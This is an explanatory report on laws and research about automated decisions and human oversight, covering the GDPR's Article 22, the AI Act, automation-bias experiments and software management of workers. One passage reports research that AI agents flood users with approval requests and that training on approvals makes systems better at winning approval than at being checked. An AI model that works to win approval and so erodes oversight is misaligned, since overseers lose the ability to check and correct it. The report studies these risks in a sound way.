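California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology that apply to larger private businesses. They cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, healthcare and work, including the suspension of independent contractors. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

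A Californian courier would get notice before the company uses the system and a chance to opt out, which Article 22 doesn't clearly provide. The company can refuse the opt-out in some circumstances, for example if it lets her appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. She can also ask how the system reached its result in her case.

The rules are also narrow because they apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The regulator had considered covering tools that merely help a person decide, but dropped this after businesses objected. A company can stay outside the rules if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This is still more demanding than simply requiring a human in the loop.

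Colorado's AI law of 2024 took the opposite approach to scope, covering any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, whether or not a human made the final choice. After an unfavourable decision, the person would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law, so people denied these rights couldn't have sued under it. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. They then appear to have replaced it, before it took effect, with a narrower law that starts in January 2027 and keeps versions of these rights. Colorado therefore provides no evidence yet about how well such a law works.

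All three models allow people to contest decisions afterwards. They differ from the EU's model, and from one another, mainly in what a company has to do before using software to make decisions.

### What the data omnibus would change

In November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the data omnibus, which would amend the contract exception in Article 22. At present, a person can argue that automation wasn't necessary because a human could have made the decision just as effectively. Under the amendment, a decision could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

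Supporters see this as a clarification. A human could, in principle, make almost any decision that software makes, only more slowly. If that ruled out the exception, a bank could hardly ever use it to offer instant online loans, and the exception would have little use. Companies unsure how a court would read "necessary" may also add a reviewer who contributes nothing. The Commission presents the whole package as simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, and says it isn't meant to weaken protection.

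Critics reply that the present test requires a company to justify removing people from a decision. A study for the European Trade Union Institute, a research body linked to trade unions, applied the proposed changes to past workplace disputes. According to Turki, the study concluded that the changes would have strengthened Uber's position, because the company could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even if employees could have done the job.

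The critics are right about this, but the amendment replaces only the first two paragraphs of Article 22, which contain the ban and its exceptions. It keeps the paragraph on safeguards. Under the amended article, the three drivers could still have insisted that a human look at their cases and hear their side, but they would have found it harder to argue that Uber had no right to let software deactivate them. In this respect EU law would move closer to the British model, in which most of the protection comes after the decision.

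Member states have changed their minds about the amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early compromise text that left Article 22 unchanged, but the amendment was back by June. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft of the member states' position, appears to restore the phrase "right not to be subject" while keeping the looser test for contracts. Its preamble adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one, but it does not compare those methods with a decision made by a person.

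The member states agreed on their final position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany had wanted the package's likely effects assessed first, but the Commission never fully did this. If the October text keeps the June wording, the Council and the Commission will broadly agree on the contract exception when the final negotiations begin.

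In June, business federations from countries including Italy, France and Poland signed the *Joint Business Statement* (2026), circulated by the Czech industry confederation (SPCR). The statement urged governments to stop the Council's compromise and simplify the rules further.

The European Parliament had not agreed a position by early December 2026 and expects to do so in February. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy parts of the omnibus. The Austrian campaign group noyb graded them in its *Ranking* by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy. The centre-right European People's Party scored worst, while the Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left had clearly positive scores. Since noyb opposes much of the omnibus, its grades are better evidence of how divided Parliament is than of which amendments are wise.

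Another part of the omnibus may matter more to people like the drivers, who learned how Uber's systems worked by requesting their data. The Commission wants to let companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer could argue that collecting evidence for a dismissal case is such a purpose. EDRi notes that the Council's early draft was stricter, requiring companies to demonstrate an abusive intention.

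In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital): Presidency note* (2026), the government chairing the talks resisted calls to let companies refuse a request on "reasonable grounds to believe" that it was excessive, warning that this would affect people's ability to exercise their rights. But the June mandate also seems to list requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure" as an example of abuse. A company would have an incentive to describe a driver's search for evidence in those terms.

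### Rights that depend on a complaint

Even without the omnibus, Article 22 helps only some of the people it is meant for. The ban applies before a decision is made, but enforcing it usually depends on someone noticing a breach. A person must realise that software judged her, suspect that something went wrong, and have time to complain. Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If half of them learn that a score was involved, a tenth of those complain, and half of the complaints succeed, 25 people get a remedy and 975 don't. These rates are invented, but even much higher ones would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

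Companies don't have to publish how many people ask for human review under Article 22, or how many succeed, so there is no direct measure of how often people use the right. The case law suggests that they seldom pursue it far. The GDPR had applied for more than five years before the Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22, in the SCHUFA case. Credit agencies were scoring people throughout those years, and the Court found that the article could apply to them, so the delay doesn't seem to be simply because companies avoided solely automated decisions.

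Lack of information is probably part of the reason. Companies must disclose in advance that they use automated decisions, but they usually do it in a privacy policy that few people read. American lenders have long had to send rejected applicants a notice that gives the main reasons for the refusal or tells them how to get them, so applicants don't need to suspect anything first. A similar duty under the GDPR would remove one obstacle, although people would still need the time and confidence to object.

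A single case can sometimes protect many people, as when OQ's complaint established a rule for credit scores across the EU. This is a good reason to keep individual rights, even if few people use them. But test cases are expensive, and they are likely to come from people backed by a union or campaign group.

Winning an ordinary complaint does much less for others. Suppose the courier proves that the app mistook a new phone for a second rider. The company has to reconsider her suspension, but Article 22 doesn't oblige it to review the suspensions of other couriers who bought new phones. A data protection authority could order that review if someone told it about the case.

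## Does requiring a human overseer keep people in control?

Article 22 mostly helps people who complain. A duty of human oversight could protect everyone else too, because someone checks the software's output whether or not anybody objects. The AI Act will require such oversight for high-risk systems. How much control it preserves depends on whether the overseers notice mistakes and have the time and authority to correct them.

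### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The examples below are invented and concern a program that ranks job applicants.

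| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter knows that the program handles foreign degrees badly, and notices when it ranks all of them last |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The screen reminds her that people tend to accept rankings too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 80 means a close match with the job description, not an 80% chance of doing the job well |
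| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can interview an applicant whom the program ranked last |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | She can halt the program before it sends out rejections |

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great harm.

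The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources, and sets no minimum time per case. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, these duties apply to listed uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

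Both articles concern what overseers are able to do. The recruiter must be able to override the program, but nobody has to show that she ever does. A company doesn't break the law merely because its recruiters accept 10,000 rankings in a row. Requiring a quota of overrides would be worse than having no such rule, since it would force recruiters to reject good recommendations. But if recruiters never use their power to override the program, it doesn't protect applicants from a faulty ranking.

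Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act only requires a provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, and that providers may treat this as a duty to display a warning. Tiredness and heavy workloads also contribute to the bias. The deployer controls both, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a similar duty into the article's requirement for training and support.

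They also identify a gap in the Act's coverage. A provider can decide for itself that a system in a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it doesn't replace or influence an assessment that a person has already completed. The oversight duty then doesn't apply, even though people may still rely too heavily on the system.

### Two experiments with biased advice

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. They first asked members of the public to act as applicants, who added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models did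 not use gender or nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then each made twelve choices between two applicants. Some had no AI advice, some had advice from a fair model, and the rest had advice from a generic one. Those with AI advice learned whether the model took gender and nationality into account. Everyone earned more if an applicant they chose performed well.

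The professionals chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, even when the AI graded one clearly above the other. They followed the fair models no more often than the generic ones, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2024), a team within the Joint Research Centre, had earlier reported that they "largely ignored AI advice".

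But the advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. Those advised by a fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by a generic model discriminated against women and Italians. Even a small influence can do this if it always favours the same group. Suppose recruiters choose between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and biased advice changes only 50 of those choices, always in the man's favour. Fifty women still lose a job. The professionals in the experiment therefore gained little from the AI's accuracy but were still influenced by its bias.

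Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so the researchers could discard the rounds of participants who picked him.

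The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations, which let them control how biased these were. With neutral recommendations or none, participants favoured white and non-white candidates at similar rates. With moderately biased ones, they copied the AI almost exactly. When the AI favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, for instance, participants did so about 75% of the time. When it recommended only white candidates for these jobs, participants favoured them about 90% of the time, and they were just as willing to follow it when it recommended only non-white candidates. Severe bias even influenced some participants who thought the recommendations were poor.

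### Why the results differ

The choice of candidates probably explains much of the difference. In the American experiment, the four serious candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the AI's suggestion. The European professionals compared people who differed in education, income and interview score, and had just said which of these mattered to them.

The Europeans also knew when a model used gender and nationality. The Americans were told only that the researchers wanted to compare AI and human recommendations and see whether the AI's saved time. The Americans came from an online research panel and received a fixed fee, whereas the Europeans worked in hiring or finance and had money at stake. Neither experiment varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how much each matters. The headline figures also measure different things. The 55% figure is how often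 people chose the higher-graded applicant in a pair, and the 90% figure is how often most of the candidates people picked came from the group the AI favoured.

Real workplaces probably include both situations. A recruiter with forty similar résumés and a deadline resembles the American participants, while an experienced loan officer with firm opinions may behave more like the Europeans. The Act's warning about automation bias is meant for people like the recruiter. But Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is good. The warning might lead such people, including the loan officer, to ignore a fair model even more often.

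Adding a person doesn't reliably improve accuracy either. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help when the AI was no better than the person, and to hurt when it was better. The comparison is demanding, because a person with AI can beat a person without it and still do worse than the AI alone. But the findings suggest that as systems improve, accuracy becomes a weaker reason for a human check, and the case for one depends more on what the person can find out that the system can't.

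### A reviewer with a thousand cases

Suppose a company's software flags 1,000 workers for suspension, 100 of them wrongly. A human reviewer overturns 30% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. She saves 30 of the wrongly flagged workers, but the other 70 still lose their shifts. She also cancels 45 of the 900 justified suspensions.

The company now makes 115 errors instead of 100. As with the benefit appeals, the total doesn't determine whether the review is worthwhile. The review does more good than harm if a wrongful suspension is more than one and a half times as bad as cancelling a justified suspension. That seems true if the offence is sharing an account, but it is much less clear if the offence is driving drunk.

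The overseer overrides 75 of 1,000 flags, and 45 of those overrides are wrong. Someone who saw only her override rate could think her record was healthy, because she clearly isn't approving everything.

Her results also depend on how long she has for each case. The catch rates in this table are invented too.

| Minutes per case | Total hours | Wrong flags caught | Right flags overturned | Wrongful suspensions left | Justified suspensions cancelled |
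|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 10% | 2% | 90 | 18 |
| 5 | 83 | 30% | 5% | 70 | 45 |
| 20 | 333 | 60% | 3% | 40 | 27 |

With one minute, the reviewer approves nearly everything. With five, she has time to develop doubts but not to settle them. With twenty, she can phone the worker and check the delivery records, so she makes fewer mistakes in both directions than with five. Moving from five minutes to twenty takes 250 more hours and saves 30 more workers. That is a little over eight hours per worker, which is small compared with someone's livelihood. But the company pays for the reviewer's time while the worker bears most of the loss from a wrongful suspension, so the company has a financial reason to prefer the one-minute review.

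More time helps a reviewer only if she can use it to learn more about the case. If the file contains only a score and the words "irregular activity", she will know no more after twenty minutes than after one.

Hurried review is also unpleasant. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

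### Who takes the blame

Legislators widely adopted human oversight before they had good evidence that it worked. Green examined 41 laws and policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement, which none of them defined. Green's main objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies require. Police in London, for example, believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk scores, but typically to detain people who would have been released based on their scores.

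Green also argues that oversight rules make faulty systems more acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that a risk score used in sentencing was imperfect, but allowed judges to consult it as long as they exercised discretion. If judges don't use that discretion well, it does little to protect defendants, but the government can still point to the judge as the safeguard.

Ben Wagner, a researcher in technology policy, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an extreme version of this problem, in which software effectively makes the decision and a person rubber-stamps it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue from the SCHUFA ruling that following the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't necessarily take such a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

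When an automated system fails, the person who clicked "approve" may take the blame, even if they had little real control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and an operator can likewise absorb blame and protect the company that built or bought the system. If a reviewer with one minute per case approves a wrongful suspension, the log will show her name and not the name of the manager who set the pace.

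*Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. People who feel this way may not take more care just because they are formally responsible.

Green would move the main check to before an algorithm is adopted. A public agency that wanted to use one for high-stakes decisions would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the proposal, and the agency couldn't go ahead without democratic approval. This would be slow, and an agency can't easily show how its staff will perform with a system they have never used. But it could test them with the system on old cases whose correct outcome is known, without affecting anyone.

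Green acknowledges that not all the evidence counts against human reviewers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to screen reports of child neglect, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the score's errors. It would therefore be useful to know what allows some reviewers to succeed.

### How automation wears down its overseers

Whether a human overseer can stay in control depends partly on practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they have to take over. A benefits officer who used to assess forty claims a week and now approves the software's assessments will gradually get worse at recognising a bad one.

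*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, searches, messages and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as trusting an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do.

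They also describe how the problem could get worse with each version of a system. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success and trains the system on them, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next version will then be harder to oversee because it is better at winning approval.

Much of the evidence for this decline comes from older forms of automation, users' own reports and early studies of other tasks, such as one that measured brain activity during essay writing, so the size of the effect on professional overseers is uncertain. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. Experience may help users do this,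 but it is unlikely to solve Bainbridge's problem, since a more reliable system gives its operator less practice.

Their remedies include asking for fewer approvals and making each one more meaningful. The delivery company's fraud agent could search records freely but would need permission to close an account. It could also present all the evidence on a courier together instead of asking for approval at every step. To keep their skills, the company's reviewers could regularly handle cases without AI.

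### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer can reduce risks if she meets four conditions. She doesn't have to meet them perfectly, and how fully she must meet each one depends on the setting.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the outcome. A "reject" button doesn't give her this power if a manager routinely restores the suspensions she cancels. She also has little causal power if she has only a fraction of a second to intervene.

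Epistemic access means the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. The American participants probably lacked it. Nobody told them about the bias, and each saw only four sets of résumés, too few to reveal a pattern. Real recruiters have a similar problem when they review one case at a time, because any single ranking can look reasonable even if the system disadvantages women overall. Statistical audits are better at finding this kind of bias.

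Some deployers can't get the information they need. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes hiring tools built on another company's general-purpose model. The firm selling the tool may not know enough about the model to explain how the tool works, which makes the tool harder for the employer to oversee.

Self-control means that the overseer can decide what to do and then do it. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind would wander.

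An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks in question. A recruiter who must both prevent unfairness and deliver the strongest shortlist has conflicting aims. If she must write a report after every override but not after an approval, she has a reason to approve. In interviews after the European experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and wanted to know whether their decisions turned out right.

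According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. Their account therefore also explains why a moral crumple zone is wrong, since it is unfair to blame a reviewer for a mistake she lacked the power, knowledge or self-control to prevent.

These conditions are realistic in some jobs. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the German research institute HIIG, argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending. For example, a loan officer who meets an applicant can learn that last year's low income was due to parental leave. Sterz and colleagues also describe systems that decide a case alone when only one answer is plausible and otherwise give a person a short list to choose from. This produces more accurate decisions on some tasks.

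But an overseer can meet all four conditions and still leave the courier with little control. Oversight can keep a company in control of its software without giving workers any control over the company. The reviewer works for the delivery company. She can discover that the courier never shared her account, but if the courier did share it while in hospital, the reviewer will probably apply the company's rule, however harsh.

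### How a regulator could test for them

A regulator could ask a company to give its reviewers fictional cases in which the software's output is known to be wrong, and to count how many of these errors they catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The company should also include cases in which the software is right, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

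Testing a reviewer with only a few planted errors can give a misleading result. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors has about a 15% chance of catching at least half of ten planted ones, but a less than 1% chance of catching at least half of fifty. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A mix-up between two people with the same name is a better test than a courier's delivery dated before the company existed, which anyone can spot.

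Override logs can show whether reviewers have the power to change decisions. The regulator would check whether an override changed the outcome, whether managers later reversed it, and whether reviewers who often disagreed with the software lost shifts or bonuses. An override rate near zero is a reason to look more closely, because reviewers may be approving whatever the software recommends, but the software may also simply be right. Comparing the logs with planted errors or later appeals would help to tell which is true.

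Time stamps are also useful evidence of whether reviewers are paying attention. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated cases take no longer than simple ones, the reviewers have probably stopped paying attention. A legal minimum of, say, five minutes per review would prevent the most rushed reviews, but a reviewer could still open the file and not read it.

The company could also have reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer. This prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and records the reviewer's independent judgment. This is harder when the software selects the cases, because a reviewer who receives only flagged files already knows the software's answer, so the company would have to mix in some files that weren't flagged. A related approach is to make the reviewer find evidence that doesn't come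 from the software, as the corroboration duty in California's SB 947 does.

This monitoring subjects reviewers to the kind of surveillance that the law is meant to restrain. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that reviewers may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job well. Reporting results for whole teams and forbidding their use to discipline reviewers would reduce the first danger. Frequently changing the planted errors would help with the second.

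Articles 14 and 26 don't prescribe any of these tests. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this obliges regulators to look at whether the safeguards work. They doubt that anyone could prove automation bias from a single decision, so records of many decisions matter. The technical standards that will add detail to the Act could require such records and refer to current research on how people work with AI.

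If reviewers keep missing most of the planted errors even with better information and more time, the company can't reasonably count them as a safeguard. It would then have to correct the software, stop using it for decisions that can lead to people losing their jobs, or convince the regulator that the system is safe enough without a reviewer.

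## How can law protect workers who are managed by software?

Someone who reviews a dismissal sees only the final decision. By then, software may have chosen the worker's shifts for months, set her pace and marked her down each time she fell behind. Workers lose much of their control through these earlier decisions, which are too minor or too frequent to appeal.

### Pace, schedule, evaluation and dismissal

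Supervisors set quotas and wrote rotas long before computers did, so workers have never had full control over either. Software mostly removes the leeway that workers had under human supervision. A foreman who walks the floor twice a day probably won't notice that a packer slowed down for ten minutes, and if he does, she can tell him that her back hurts. A scanner that logs every parcel records the slowdown but not the reason for it.

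Software can also penalize workers for choices they are formally free to make. Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave couriers worse access to shifts after they missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. Ratings can have a similar effect. Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

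Software in British call centres scores workers' conversations. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports that 81.3% of the telecoms and finance call-centre workers who answered a survey face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which estimates the mood of a call. Union representatives said the scores can change variable pay by up to 40%. Workers reported unexplained drops in their scores, and some feared that the software penalised their accent. They felt less negative about the tools where managers could correct mistakes and workers could challenge a score. Correction may help, although employers who offer it may also be better in other ways.

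Dismissal is the most serious of these decisions, and mistaken dismissals seem to be common on platforms. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those, or about one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

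### Amazon's Baltimore warehouse

The best-known case of automated dismissal involves ordinary employees at an Amazon warehouse. In September 2018, responding to a complaint, a lawyer for Amazon wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that hears complaints about unfair labour practices. The lawyer wrote that Amazon had dismissed "hundreds" of workers at one site between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity targets. The letter described a system that tracks each person's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public.

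Amazon said it had fired roughly 300 full-time workers at its Baltimore warehouse for low productivity. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees when Lecher's article came out, so Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, which reposts part of that article, puts the annual rate of firings for productivity alone at more than 10%.

Amazon replied that supervisors could override the process. In a statement quoted in KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired employees, and said it coached people who fell short.

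The letter and the first reply can both be true, because a system can issue a dismissal without a supervisor's input and still let a supervisor cancel it. Amazon also had reason to describe the system differently on the two occasions. An employer accused of treating someone unfairly benefits from showing that software applied the same standard to everybody. Once newspapers were writing about robots firing people, Amazon benefited more from emphasising the supervisors' role.

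The supervisors' control depends on how often they overrode the system and on what grounds. The 300 dismissals can't show this because they exclude workers whose dismissal a supervisor prevented. Even a conscientious supervisor could only exempt individuals from a quota. If the quota was too high for a fifty-year-old with a bad knee, exempting workers one at a time would have left that quota in place for everyone else.

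### How common is it?

Between June and August 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about algorithmic management. The managers answered for workplaces with at least 20 people. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results, and Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, gives more of the figures.

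| Share of firms that use software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Evaluate workers in any way | 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% | – |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% | – |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% | – |

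More than three-quarters of the American firms used at least ten of the fifteen kinds of tool in the survey, while European firms typically used three to five. The top row doesn't show this difference because it counts any firm that uses even one tool, such as a program to write its rota.

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is in Europe vary widely. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), cites one survey in which it affects 42.3% of EU workers, from 27% in Greece to 70% in Denmark, and another in which 14.5% of firms use it. The surveys differ in their questions and respondents, and the OECD's broad definition partly explains its high figures. But figures ranged from 4% to 67% within a single survey that used the same question for managers in every country, so differences in definition are unlikely to explain that gap.

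### Does the law explain the gap?

Stan's article attributes the gap in sanctions to the law and reports that the OECD does too. But the OECD's own summary lists regulation as one of several factors that can explain lower adoption of such tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and negotiation between them. Among firms that used no such tools, the most common reason was cost. The second most common was staff resistance in Europe and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States.

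Neither the Platform Work Directive nor the AI Act can explain the gap. The EU adopted the directive in October 2024, after the survey had ended, and none of the AI Act's duties applied yet. If European law explains the gap, it must be older law, such as the GDPR, national rules on dismissal, or the rights of works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European firms.

European technology law also doesn't easily explain why so few Japanese firms use software to sanction workers. Japan has no equivalent of Article 22. Japanese firms use these tools less overall, but even among those that use some tool, only about one in forty uses software to sanction workers, compared with one in twenty in Europe and three in four in the United States. Dismissal law could explain the pattern in all three places. Employers in Japan and Europe need good grounds to dismiss a worker, while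 most American employers need no reason. A firm that must defend a dismissal in court may not want to rely on a score it can't explain.

American firms are about six times as likely as European firms to use software to reward good work, and about seventeen times as likely to use it for sanctions. Employment law rarely discourages rewards, so it doesn't explain the whole gap. A crude reading is that some general difference, perhaps in management style or software spending, accounts for the factor of six, and that something specific to punishment accounts for the rest. The second factor could plausibly be dismissal law, or it could be managers' reluctance to admit that software disciplines their staff, which may be stronger in Europe.

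A comparison between countries at one moment can't separate these causes. A better test would follow similar employers on both sides of a state border before and after one state changed its law, and California is about to make such a test possible.

Stan also reports that most of the tools in the survey aren't AI. The OECD makes the weaker claim that they are "not necessarily AI-powered", and that laws about AI therefore cover only some of them. Under several of the laws below, the rights of a worker who loses her job over a quota depend on whether a neural network or a spreadsheet calculated it, even though the effect on her is much the same.

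### The EU's Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive avoids that problem by regulating automated systems of any kind, but it covers only work organised through digital platforms.

Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* bars platforms from using automated systems to process data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, or to collect data while a worker isn't working or offering to work. Platforms also may not use these systems to infer traits such as ethnic origin, health or religion, or to predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as by joining a union or a strike. The ban on such predictions protects workers' bargaining power as well as their privacy, since a platform that can predict a strike can quietly give the organisers less work.

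Article 7 even limits how a platform detects account sharing. The app may compare a courier's selfie with her own profile photo, but it may not search for her face in a database of other people's photos.

Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, by their first working day at the latest, which systems monitor them and which make or support decisions. For the decision systems, the platform must also name the main parameters and their relative importance. A courier could learn, for instance, that refusing jobs lowers her ranking more than arriving late does. The platform must also inform workers before it makes a change that affects them, and whenever they ask.

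Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still set prices, rank couriers and assign jobs. A platform that wants to get rid of a courier could therefore leave her account open and send her almost no jobs. The rule on equivalent harm ought to cover this, but she would first have to notice that the platform was deliberately giving her less work.

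The staff who review such decisions have unusual protection, because the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. This addresses one reason human overseers fail, which is that they can be punished for disagreeing with the software. The platform must also assess its systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

Besides the written reasons and the reply within two weeks, Article 11 gives the courier a contact person to discuss the decision with. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or abandoning it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this duty could protect couriers who never complain.

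The rules in Articles 7 to 11 apply to self-employed people as well as employees, but Article 12, which deals most directly with pace, protects only employees. It forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. According to an estimate quoted in MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), 93% of EU platform workers are formally self-employed, and about 5 million of them may in fact be employees. These workers may gain employee protections through Article 5, which presumes that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country decides which facts count, so the same courier could be an employee in one country but not in another.

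Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only member states to meet the December deadline, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

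### California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, nicknamed the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027 it applies to public and private employers of any size, and it covers workplaces such as warehouses and offices.

The law's main distinction is between relying "solely" and relying "primarily" on an automated decision system. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which bars an employer from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the output. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

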